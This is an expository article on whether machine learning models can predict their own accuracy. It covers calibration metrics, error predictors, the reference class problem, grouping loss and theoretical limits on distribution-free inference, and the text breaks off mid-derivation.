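# Can a model be trained to predict its own accuracy?

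## What it would mean for a model to predict its own accuracy

Predicting a model's accuracy means estimating how likely it is to answer a given input correctly, or what share of a set of inputs it will answer correctly. The models in question are mostly classifiers, which assign an input such as a photograph or a medical scan to one of a fixed list of categories, and language models, which produce text. Both make mistakes that tend to look just like their right answers. A trustworthy estimate of the chance of error would let people rely on a model where it does well and check it elsewhere. The obvious way to get one is to record the model's past successes and failures and train a second model on that record.

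### Correctness, accuracy and confidence

The correctness of a single answer is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Accuracy is the share of right answers over a stated group of inputs. For example, a classifier that labels 1,000 photographs and gets 900 right has an accuracy of 90% on those photographs. Accuracy can also be measured over repeated answers to the same input, which can differ because a language model usually picks its words partly at random.

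A loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and its average is the error rate, here 10%. When some wrong answers are closer than others, the loss can depend on the size of the error. For example, a forecast of 18 degrees on a day that reaches 21 has a squared loss of 9.

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer being right. A classifier normally computes a probability for every category, and the highest serves as its confidence. A language model can also write its confidence as a percentage when prompted to.

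Nothing described so far ensures that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The usual test is calibration, which compares confidence with accuracy across all inputs given the same confidence. In the standard illustration, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 80 out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. They also found that the image classifiers of their day failed this test, mostly by being too confident.

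Few answers share exactly the same confidence, so in practice researchers sort answers into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy in it. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It assigns 60 of them a confidence of 0.90 and gets 48 right, a gap of 0.10. It assigns the other 40 a confidence of 0.60 and gets 26 right, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. A bin can have a small gap even if its inputs have very different chances of success. Multicalibration is a stricter condition that requires confidence to match accuracy within each of many groups.

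### Ranking errors and scoring forecasts

Discrimination is a separate property, which measures how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

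AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Dividing every confidence by 100 leaves it unchanged, even though the resulting numbers make no sense as probabilities. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) stress that calibration and ranking are independent, so a perfectly calibrated score may not rank correct predictions above incorrect ones at all, and a score that ranks them perfectly may still be terribly calibrated.

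Proper scoring rules, which are penalties on probability forecasts, respond to both. The average penalty is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, the penalty is 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so at the same confidence the penalty is 0.11 if the answer is right and 2.30 if it is wrong.

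An example shows why the penalty should be proper. If an answer has a true 0.7 chance of being right, a confidence of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and moving up to 0.9 or down to 0.5 raises it to 0.25. If the penalty is the plain gap between confidence and outcome instead of the squared gap, the expected penalty is 0.42 at a confidence of 0.7 and only 0.30 at a confidence of 1. A model trained with that penalty on ones and zeros would therefore learn to exaggerate its confidence.

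### A calibrated model that cannot find its errors

Suppose the earlier classifier, which got 900 of 1,000 answers right, reports 90% confidence every time. We'll call this the flat model. Its ECE is zero because all its answers fall in a single bin, where confidence exactly matches accuracy. But its confidence can't be used to identify errors, because right and wrong answers all get the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

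A sorting model might give the same 1,000 answers but report 0.99 on 800 of them, of which 792 are right, and 0.54 on the other 200, of which 108 are right.

| | Flat model | Sorting model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.058 |
| Log loss | 0.325 | 0.183 |

Someone who checks the sorting model's 200 doubtful answers will find 92 of the 100 errors, but with the flat model they would have to pick 200 answers at random and would find about 20. Both models have the same accuracy and ECE, the two figures that papers on calibration most often report.

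In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) built a flat model from a widely used image classifier. They measured the classifier's accuracy on 10,000 images, then used that one number as its confidence on each of 40,000 others. The answers did not change, so accuracy stayed at 85.14%. The ECE, the usual measure of calibration error, fell from 0.094 to 0.002. That was well below the 0.026 they got from temperature scaling, a standard correction that rescales all the model's confidences with one fitted number.

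With the constant, log loss more than doubled, from 0.65 to 1.45, but much of that 1.45 is a side effect of Chidambaram and Ge having to spread the leftover probability evenly over 999 other categories. The Brier score got worse more modestly, from 0.227 to 0.275. The clearest objection to the constant is still its AUROC, which is 0.5 for any constant.

Even a confidence score that ranks answers well doesn't guarantee that any one answer is correct. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.96 for several systems. Among the answers to which one of them, Jev, gave a confidence of at least 0.97, 6 of 819 were wrong in Portuguese and 5 of 862 in English. Both error rates are below the 3% expected from a calibrated score of 0.97, but a user who received one of those eleven wrong answers would still have seen a confidence of at least 0.97 beside it.

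### Three forecasts that are easy to confuse

"How likely is the model to be right?" can ask for three different things, depending on what the forecaster has in hand.

One way a model can predict its own accuracy is to estimate whether an answer it has already given is right, using the question, the answer and any written reasoning.

Another is to forecast success before the model answers, using only the question to estimate how often the model would solve it. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, argue that this requires different training data from judging an answer after it is given. Suppose a language model solves a problem in three of eight attempts. A forecast made before answering should aim at 3/8, while a judgement made afterwards should aim at 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one.

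A model usually predicts its accuracy better after it has produced an answer, but not always. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for their confidence before and after solving each problem. On mathematics, Claude's AUROC rose from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.79. On logic puzzles, it fell from 0.77 to 0.70, and the ECE worsened from 0.34 to 0.47.

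The remaining task is to forecast accuracy on a whole dataset. For example, a hospital considering a classifier wants to know what share of its own patients the classifier will classify correctly. A natural estimate is the classifier's average confidence over those patients. On the 1,000 inputs above, the average is 90% for both the flat model and the sorting model, which exactly matches their accuracy. The flat model therefore forecasts its overall accuracy perfectly, even though its confidences are useless for judging a single answer.

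A model can also rank cases well but give probabilities that are too low or too high overall. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. This is a probability of disease, whereas confidence is a probability of being right, but the arithmetic is the same. In 894 women whose data were not used to build the model, ADNEX ranked malignant tumours above benign ones with an AUROC of 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than the sum of its probabilities.

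### The simple proposal

The recipe for an error predictor is short.

1. Take a finished model and a set of inputs with known answers that played no part in its training.
2. Run the model on them and write down a 1 for each right answer and a 0 for each wrong one.
3. Train an error predictor to estimate that mark from the input, using a proper scoring rule as the penalty. It may also receive the model's confidence, or its answer if the task is to judge answers already given.
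4. Test the error predictor on further inputs that neither model has met.
5. Apply it to new inputs, where nobody knows the right answer.

*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general version that uses ordinary regression to predict whatever loss the user cares about. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues) calls the trained predictor an "assessor".

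The inputs in step 1 have to be held out because a model is usually more accurate on its own training data than on new data. Guo and colleagues observed that after their networks had learned to classify nearly all of their training examples correctly, further training could still lower the log loss by raising the confidence. If a model is right on 99.9% of its training inputs and 90% of new ones, 10,000 training inputs would give the error predictor only 10 errors to learn from, while 10,000 held-out inputs would give it about 1,000. An error predictor trained on the training inputs would therefore predict almost no errors. Step 4 needs fresh data for the same reason, since an error predictor can also memorise its training data. All of this assumes that the new inputs resemble the held-out ones. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, known as distribution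 shift, can make the estimates inaccurate.

Zhou and colleagues describe an early trial on four versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which had to reformat messy data. The assessor used features of the task and the model to predict the chance of success before the model ran. Rejecting every task with a predicted chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the right answers. The language models' own confidence was a slightly better predictor (a Brier score of 0.096 against 0.125 for the largest version), but getting it required running the model first.

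One reason to want an error predictor is to save that cost. A model could also use it to abstain when its predicted accuracy is low, or to pass the case to a person or a stronger model. Guo and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic network that refers patients to doctors when it is unsure of the diagnosis. Developers could use the predictions to choose what to label next, spending their labeling budget on the kinds of input where the model does badly.

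These uses do not all need the same properties. Jaeger and colleagues point out that good ranking is enough for sending the worst 20% of cases to a doctor, because the cut-off can be found on held-out data and then applied. A cut-off based on costs also requires accurate probabilities. If a check costs $1 and an error costs $10, a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds 0.1. That rule works only if cases given a 0.1 chance of error turn out to be wrong about one time in ten.

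### What the errors are made of

A 0 in the record may mean that the model was wrong or that the label was. The same classifier could have an error rate of 10% at two clinics for different reasons. In one, the staff mislabel a tenth of the scans, so even a flawless classifier would score 90%. In the other, the labels are right, but the scans come from a machine unlike any in the training data. Training on scans from that machine would probably help the second clinic, but it would not help the first.

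Researchers call noise in the data aleatoric uncertainty and the model's lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. The standard survey of the distinction is Hüllermeier and Waegeman's *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019). Noise includes bad labels and real overlap between categories, as when two diseases look identical on a scan. To a first approximation, more data reduces the lack of knowledge but not the noise. However, *JUCAL* (2026) notes that noise can shrink if someone measures an additional feature, such as a blood test that separates the two diseases. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes a lack of knowledge that no amount of data from the same source would remove, though a single example from elsewhere would.

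An error rate counts both the model's mistakes and faults in the benchmark, and the faults can far outnumber the mistakes. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine questions that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had apparently failed on every attempt. On three benchmarks that draw on public exercises, the physicists traced 148 of 152 such failures to faulty questions, reference answers or grading, and only four to the model's own errors. For example, an automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same value. These were the questions with the worst record, so benchmark faults would explain a lower proportion of failures in general. Still, an error predictor trained on those 152 marks would have learned mainly to predict faults in the benchmarks.

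A harder problem would remain even if every answer were marked without error. Each mark is a one or a zero, but the model has to predict a rate, which exists only over a group of inputs or repeated answers. Each input belongs to many groups with different rates, and choosing among them is called the reference class problem. Even a large dataset may contain few groups that are both distinct from one another and big enough to measure well.

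## Why accuracy belongs to groups of inputs

The simple proposal may have a problem even before anyone collects data, because it assumes that a model has a definite accuracy on each input, which the error predictor can learn to estimate. The argument against that assumption has four premises.

1. A model's answer to one input is right or wrong, so it yields a single 1 or 0.
2. Accuracy is a rate, and a rate needs many answers.
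3. Each input belongs to many groups, and the model's accuracy differs from group to group.
4. Nothing about the input settles which of those groups should supply its rate.

If all four premises hold, "the accuracy on this input" is undefined until someone chooses a group of inputs. The premises are mostly true, but each has exceptions or counterarguments that affect how much an error predictor can learn.

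### One answer, one mark

Dawid (2018), in *On Individual Risk*, discusses researchers who wanted a margin of error for the predicted risk that one particular person will become violent. They illustrated their method with a card game that the player wins unless the card is a diamond. Over 10,000 deals, the player should win about 75% of the time, with a margin of 74% to 76%. For a single deal, they calculated a margin of 12% to 99%. Dawid objects that the success rate on one deal can only be 0% or 100%, so the interval is meaningless. Likewise, each scan in an error predictor's training data has only one mark, right or wrong, so the success rate on that scan can only be 0% or 100%.

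If the right answer is fixed, each answer a model gives is either correct or incorrect, and an ideal error predictor would output 1 or 0 instead of a rate. But predicting correctness perfectly amounts to knowing the right answer. Suppose a classifier labels scans as healthy or diseased, and a second model always detects the classifier's errors. Flipping the label on those scans would give a perfect classifier. With 1,000 categories, learning that one answer is wrong still leaves 999 others, but if the second model can correctly assess any proposed answer, checking the categories one by one will find the right one.

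Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. Anyone can check a proposed factorisation by multiplying the factors, even if finding them would take a computer years. But there is no obvious shortcut for checking the label on a photograph. In tasks like that, a perfect error predictor is about as hard to build as a perfect model, so a realistic one will have to output numbers between 0 and 1, and each number has to be a rate over some group of inputs.

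### Repeated answers to one question

A language model can give different answers to the same input, so we can measure its accuracy on a single question. If it answers a question 100 times and gets it right 37 times, its accuracy on that question is about 37%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

Dawid has a similar example about a student, Karl, who is about to sit a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be his own failure rate across all his exams, or the failure rate of all students in statistics. If Karl can resit as often as he likes, it could also be his failure rate over repeated attempts at that one exam. These rates will usually differ. Even the rate over resits can be a strange measure of his risk on the first attempt, although it looks like the best candidate because no further information about other students or exams would change it. If each failure lowers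 Karl's confidence and makes the next failure more likely, his long-run rate will depend on how his early attempts happened to go.

A language model with fixed weights avoids that difficulty if every attempt starts afresh, because no attempt can influence the next and all have the same chance of success. Its accuracy on one question is therefore better defined than Karl's, but it is still a rate over a group of answers, those the model would give to the same wording under the same settings. Rewording the question can change the rate. If the model always picks its most probable next word, every attempt should come out the same, and the rate is again 0 or 1.

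Measuring this accuracy also requires an answer key, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 100 times is perfectly consistent but has an accuracy of zero. This accuracy is the right target only for a forecast made before the model answers. The error predictor has to learn from other inputs to judge an answer already given, or to predict the errors of a classifier that always gives the same image the same label.

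### The reference class problem

A single input belongs to many groups, and a model's accuracy can differ between them. Suppose a chest X-ray classifier is given a new scan of a 70-year-old woman, taken on a portable machine. The classifier was right on 94% of all past scans, 97% of those of women over 65 and 81% of those taken on portable machines, and the new scan belongs to all three groups.

This is the reference class problem. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) traces it to John Venn and to Hans Reichenbach, who named it. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it affects every major interpretation of probability, and he saw little prospect of a theory that identifies the "right" group. He suggested treating conditional probabilities as the basic kind. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) quotes his example of John Smith, a consumptive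 Englishman aged 50. One can state the probability that Smith will reach 61 given those facts about him, but on this view there is no further probability that belongs to Smith himself.

The candidate rates can differ widely. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) repeats a well-known example about gatecrashers. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 boy scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the scouts and 33% based on the Canadians.

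These counts happen to show that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, which makes eleven, but only ten people paid in total, so one of them must be both a scout and a Canadian. Alfred is the only person who is both. Real records seldom overlap in a way that settles an individual case.

Even a narrow group, such as portable scans of women over 65, can be narrowed further by adding another fact, such as the hospital or the patient's weight. With 20 yes-or-no facts about each scan, every scan belongs to more than a million groups, because each fact can be used or ignored. Using all 20 facts gives the narrowest groups, but it divides the scans into more than a million cells. Even a dataset of a million scans would then have about one scan per cell, which again leaves only a single right-or-wrong mark to measure accuracy from.

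Dawid uses the term "deep" risk for the limit that the rate might approach as the description gets more detailed, but sees little evidence that this limit exists. Even for a coin toss, enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the air might make the outcome predictable, so that the deep probability would be 0 or 1. The case is clearer for a classifier, because it always gives the same answer to the same image. If the image also determines the right label, the accuracy given a complete description is 0 or 1. An accuracy of 81% or 97% exists only at some intermediate level of detail, and the input doesn't determine which level to use.

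### Starting from the individual forecasts

So far the reasoning has gone from groups to individuals, by measuring a rate over a group and applying it to one member. Dawid contrasts this with reasoning from individuals to groups, which starts with a probability for every case, from any source, and tests those probabilities against what happened over groups of cases. The test doesn't require a "true" probability for each case. It is also the natural way to test an error predictor, which outputs a number for every input.

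How much the test proves depends on which groups of inputs it checks. Dawid imagines a place where it rains every other day and a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain. Across all days the forecasts are calibrated, since it rains on half of them. But on odd-numbered days it rains either always or never, so the forecaster fails the test on that group.

The strictest test in Dawid's series requires forecasts to match the outcomes on every group that someone could pick out using only the forecaster's information. He proved in 1982 that if two forecasters with the same information both pass, their forecasts must converge in the long run. This seems to answer the reference class problem, because the group rates together determine the individual forecasts.

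Dawid himself sets out serious limits to this result. The agreement holds only as the sequence of cases goes to infinity, so a forecaster could change the forecasts for any finite number of cases and still pass. No method can guarantee forecasts that pass. The result is also relative to the information used. On the days when one forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain, a better-informed forecaster might give anything from 0% to 100%, as long as those forecasts average 40%. Both sets of forecasts are valid for the information behind them. With finite data the limits are stricter, and impossibility theorems restrict what any method can establish about a single input.

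### Reading a calibrated score as one person's chance

Hu applies the reference class problem to risk scores, such as those courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. Hu disputes a common claim in writing on fairness, that a score calibrated within each racial group "means the same thing" for everyone who receives it. The counterexample has eight groups of equal size, one for each combination of two races, two ages and two sexes. Everyone has a score of 8, which is supposed to mean an 80% chance of the outcome. One of these people is Emily, a white woman aged 20.

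| Group that includes Emily | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. Emily's 8 could therefore mean 80%, 67.5% or 70%, depending on which group she is counted in. The 70% comes from the narrowest group in the table, but it is still a group rate, and grouping by another fact about Emily could change it again.

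Hu adds that calibration would fix the meaning of every score only if it held in every group a person belongs to, which only a perfect predictor could achieve. For any other predictor, one can define a group that contains only the people it got wrong. This is correct, but its practical importance is limited because nobody can identify that group before the outcomes are known. Dawid's test excludes such groups for the same reason, and multicalibration also works with groups that can be identified in advance. Hu replies that multicalibration helps only to the extent that it comes close to solving the reference class problem.

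The rest of her criticism also applies to a model's confidence. We choose to treat an answer as typical of the answers given with the same confidence, and someone who knows that the scan came from a portable machine may have good reason to choose a different group.

### Grouping loss

The cost of treating unlike inputs alike has a name, grouping loss, and an exact definition. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2023), in *Beyond Calibration: Estimating the Grouping Loss of Modern Neural Networks*, start from a result by Kull and Flach that splits the expected penalty under a proper scoring rule into three parts. For the Brier score, the split is:

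$$\mathbb{E}[(S-Y)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(Q-Y)^2]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

Here $S$ is the score and $Y$ is the outcome, 1 or 0. $C$ is the actual rate of $Y=1$ among all inputs with the same score, and $Q$ is the true probability that $Y=1$ given the full input.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues give the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a 0.6 probability of cancer to a set of people, 60% of whom have it. The set might consist of one half in which everyone has cancer and another in which 20% do. The expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, none of which is calibration loss. The cancer rate in each half differs from 0.6 by 0.4, so giving both halves the same score adds a grouping loss of 0.4² = 0.16, two thirds of the total. The remaining 0.08 is irreducible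 and comes from the half in which only some people have cancer.

For an error predictor, $Y$ is whether the model's answer is right. The flat model described earlier, which gives 90% confidence every time, had a Brier score of 0.090, and the sorting model had 0.058. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the difference of 0.032 is grouping loss, which the sorting model avoids by separating doubtful answers from safe ones. Recalibration would not help the flat model, because inputs that shared a score would still share one afterwards.

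### Estimating grouping loss in real networks

Nobody can calculate grouping loss directly, because $Q$ is unknown. Perez-Lebel and colleagues instead estimate a lower bound, in four steps.

1. Sort the answers into 15 bins by confidence.
2. Using half of the data, train a decision tree in each bin to divide the inputs into regions where the network is right more often or less often. The tree works from the features that the network computes just before its final layer.
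3. Using the other half, measure the accuracy in each region and how widely these accuracies spread around the bin's average.
4. Subtract the spread expected from chance, since each region holds few inputs, and the spread that comes from putting slightly different confidences in one bin.

If a bin with an accuracy of 0.7 splits into two equal regions with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, the lower bound on its grouping loss is 0.1² = 0.01. The true loss could be larger, because accuracy may also vary within each region.

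They applied this to image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They tested them on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on 30,000 images showing the same kinds of object in other forms, such as paintings, toys and tattoos. They also tested BART, a language model from 2019, on matching questions to topics, using five topics from its training and five new ones. The table gives some of the results before and after recalibration.

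| Model and test data | Accuracy | Calibration loss before | Grouping loss before (lower bound) | Grouping loss after (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Tiny, photographs | 82.1% | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny, paintings etc. | 29.0% | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| ViT B-16, photographs | 81.1% | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| ViT B-16, paintings etc. | 30.1% | 0.044 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
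| BART, familiar topics | 88.2% | 0.026 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| BART, new topics | 71.1% | 0.091 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

Recalibration removed essentially all of the image classifiers' calibration loss but left their grouping loss about the same. On the paintings and toys, the recalibrated ConvNeXt Tiny was still much too confident about some kinds of image and not confident enough about others. The two classifiers had similar accuracy on that test, but ConvNeXt Tiny had nearly twice the estimated grouping loss of the other.

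The zeros for familiar data don't mean that the confidence was right for each photograph. The network always gives the same answer to the same photograph, and most photographs have one right label, so $Q$ is nearly always 0 or 1. By the definition above, almost all of the penalty left after calibration must be grouping loss. The decision trees found hardly any of it because the network's features contained little information about $Q$ beyond what was already in its confidence.

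An error predictor that uses the same features would therefore add little on familiar data. It could add more under distribution shift, but the trees that found those differences were trained on labelled examples of the paintings and toys, which someone with only the original photographs would not have.

*Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) looks for the same problem in models that write their answers. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues asked Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023, when each of about 5,000 people was born, and measured its confidence by how well its repeated answers agreed. Confidence was close to accuracy across the whole group and satisfactory for Americans and French people, but it was far off for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

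Yet the estimated grouping loss on that task was only 0.002, out of a Brier score of 0.114. The estimate may be low partly because it is a lower bound, but a large error in a small group also adds little to an average. If a group makes up 2% of the inputs and its accuracy is 30 percentage points below the average for inputs with the same score, it adds only about 0.02 × 0.3² = 0.0018 to the grouping loss.

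### When two error predictors disagree

Two error predictors can have the same Brier score and still disagree about many inputs. The inputs they disagree about form a group for testing them, so the choice of group is not entirely arbitrary. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, use such groups to prove that there is a way to decide between predictors that disagree on a large scale.

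Suppose there are 10,000 fresh inputs with known answers. On 1,000 of them, predictor A gives the model a 0.9 chance of being right and predictor B gives it 0.6. These forecasts are 0.3 apart, so at least one must be off by 0.15 or more, whatever the model's accuracy on those inputs. The model is right on 650 of them, an accuracy of 0.65, so A is too high by 0.25 and B is too low by 0.05. Subtracting 0.25 from A's forecasts on those inputs lowers its overall Brier score by 0.1 × 0.25² = 0.00625. Adding 0.05 to B's would improve its score slightly.

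The full procedure repeats this step. It separates the inputs where A is higher from those where B is higher, finds the largest error and corrects it. If the predictors differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on a share $\alpha$ of inputs, there is always a correction that lowers one of their Brier scores by at least $\alpha\varepsilon^2/8$, or half that after the procedure's rounding. A Brier score cannot fall below zero, so the procedure must end, and it ends only when the share of inputs with a difference above $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\alpha$.

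The amount of data needed is moderate. Measuring the rate in one group that makes up a share $\alpha$ of the inputs takes on the order of $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ examples, and reconciling two predictors takes on the order of $1/(\alpha^3\varepsilon^2)$. If $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.1, that is roughly 1,000 examples for measuring the rate and 100,000 for reconciling the predictors, leaving out constants and logarithms. The number of examples needed does not grow with the complexity of the predictors.

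The procedure guarantees agreement, but the predictors may agree on an estimate that is far from the truth. Roth and colleagues compare a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain with one in which God decided at random, before time began, which days would be wet. Nobody could tell the two apart from records of rain alone. A classifier is more like the second world, because whether it is right about a given image is already fixed. Two error predictors that both give 0.9 for every input already agree, so the procedure has nothing to reconcile, even if neither predictor can identify a single error.

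Some disagreements remain after two models are reconciled. Roth and colleagues imagine Kasey, one of the 1% of people about whom the models still differ. They can't say what Kasey's true probability is, but they point out that such cases are rare enough to send to a panel of experts, or to decide in the person's favour. Roth and Tolbert conclude that the reference class problem remains unsolved for a single individual but becomes much less serious for a model that makes many predictions. That seems right. The fourth premise still holds for any one input, but it doesn't follow that an error predictor's outputs are arbitrary when taken together.

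### Choosing the group by its purpose

Höltgen goes further and argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". In his view, every probability comes from a method that reduces a situation to a simplified description and then turns that description into a number, and there is no true probability for the method to discover. Probabilities are useful because they predict totals, so the forecasts over a given set of cases should add up to the number of events that occur. Different methods achieve this on different sets, so people should choose a method that works on the sets they care about.

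He illustrates this with umbrellas. Suppose carrying one on a dry day causes 1 unit of inconvenience, and getting caught in the rain without one causes 3. The best policy is then to take an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 25%. To predict how well this policy will turn out over many days, the forecasts don't have to be right about any particular day. Their chances of rain only need to add up to the number of rainy days, both among the days above 25% and among the days below it. Similarly, suppose a hospital sends a scan to a radiologist whenever the predicted chance of error is above 10%. The hospital can predict how many errors the radiologist will see and how many will go unreviewed if the error predictor's totals are right both above and below 10%.

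Höltgen accepts that a probability depends on how someone describes the case, but denies that this is a defect. His position is convincing for decisions that people make many times with similar stakes, but weaker for rare, grave ones. He grants that a few high-stakes decisions, such as the choice of a breast cancer treatment, are too few to rely on the totals being right, although a good record on past cases still gives some reason to trust the forecast. Choosing groups by purpose also doesn't supply the data needed to measure accuracy on them. A hospital that cares about portable scans of women over 65 still needs enough of those scans, with known answers, to measure how often the classifier is right.

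## What finite data can show about a single input

More data makes a group's accuracy easier to measure. If enough data let the groups shrink until each held a single input, the reference class problem would disappear. Several theorems show how far the groups can shrink in this way. They apply to any outcome that is either 1 or 0, including whether a model's answer is right (1) or wrong (0).

The goal is to estimate the true success rate at an input, written $Q$ in the formula for grouping loss. This rate can lie between 0 and 1 if labellers disagree, if a language model varies its answers, or if the error predictor sees only part of the input. For a classifier with fixed answers and certain labels, it is 0 or 1.

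If an error predictor gives 0.9 for a new scan, that number is more informative when the true rate must lie between 0.88 and 0.92 than when it could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. A 90% confidence interval is valid if it contains the true rate for at least 90% of new inputs. It is distribution-free if it stays valid whatever distribution the data came from.

### Why the interval cannot shrink to a point

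Barber (2020) proved in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* that when inputs never recur exactly, as with continuous measurements, a distribution-free interval for the success rate can't shrink to zero width, no matter how much data is available. This holds even if the interval is allowed to miss the true rate on one input in ten.

Two sources of scans can show why. They differ in the same way as the random and predetermined rain described earlier. With the even source, the model has a 90% chance of being right on every scan. With the patchwork source, it is certain to be right on 90% of scans and wrong on the other 10%, which are scattered without any visible pattern. On a million different scans from either source, the model would get about 900,000 right and 100,000 wrong, in no particular order.

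Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give a short proof that builds a patchwork out of the even source.

1. Draw a very long list of scans from the even source, say a trillion trillion, and record whether the model was right on each.
2. Define a new source that picks scans at random from this list and always returns the recorded mark. Each scan now has a fixed mark, so its true success rate is 0 or 1.
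3. Take a million scans from the new source. Almost certainly no scan comes up twice, so the sample looks exactly like one from the even source.
4. For the new source, a valid interval has to contain the true rate on 90% of new scans, and the true rate there is the mark. Since the data don't reveal the source, the interval must also contain the mark 90% of the time under the even source.

So a valid interval for the success rate has to be good enough to predict the mark itself. Barber's formula gives the smallest possible average width of a 90% interval if the success rate is the same at every input:

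| True success rate | Smallest average width |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.05 |

A trivial interval achieves the 0.50 in the middle row. It runs from a random number between 0 and 1 up to 1. Under the even source, it contains the true rate of 0.9 nine times out of ten. Under the patchwork source, it contains the true rate on every scan the model gets right, which is again nine out of ten.

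An estimate can be accurate despite the theorem. An error predictor that outputs 0.9 for every scan is exactly right under the even source, but no amount of data can prove it. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a certified limit on its average error would have to be at least 0.09, the variance of a mark with a 90% chance of being 1. The Brier score on held-out data can't distinguish the two sources, because it is 0.09 under both. That score is entirely irreducible loss under the even source and entirely grouping loss under the patchwork source.

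When a classifier's answers are fixed and the labels are certain, its accuracy is 1 on some inputs and 0 on others. Narrow intervals around these values are possible in principle, but only for someone who can work out whether each answer is right.

### When inputs repeat

The proof relies on never seeing the same input twice. In *Distribution-free inference for regression*, Lee and Barber (2021) studied the cases between that extreme and the easy one, where a few inputs each appear many times. They measure how varied a source's inputs are by its effective support size $M$, the number of distinct inputs needed to cover most of what it produces. $M$ can be far smaller than the number of possible inputs. For example, a form with many questions allows a huge number of combinations of answers, but most of them may rarely occur.

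With $n$ examples, the narrowest possible width scales as

$$\frac{M^{1/4}}{n^{1/2}}$$

until $M$ reaches about $n^2$. Beyond that, the width stops shrinking, just as it does for inputs that never recur.

The threshold is $n^2$ because the useful information comes from pairs of examples with the same input. A sample of $n$ examples contains about $n^2/2$ pairs. If all $M$ inputs are equally common, each pair matches with probability $1/M$, so we expect about $n^2/(2M)$ matches. For a million examples:

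| Distinct inputs $M$ | Expected matching pairs | Scale of the width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 500,000 | 0.03 |
| 100 million | 5,000 | 0.1 |
| 10 billion | 50 | 0.3 |
| 1 trillion | 0.5 | 1 |

The second row is surprising, because about 99% of new inputs there would have no match among the million examples. The matching pairs still help because they show how far off the error predictor is. Let $g$ be its guess at an input, and let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be two independent marks at that input. Then

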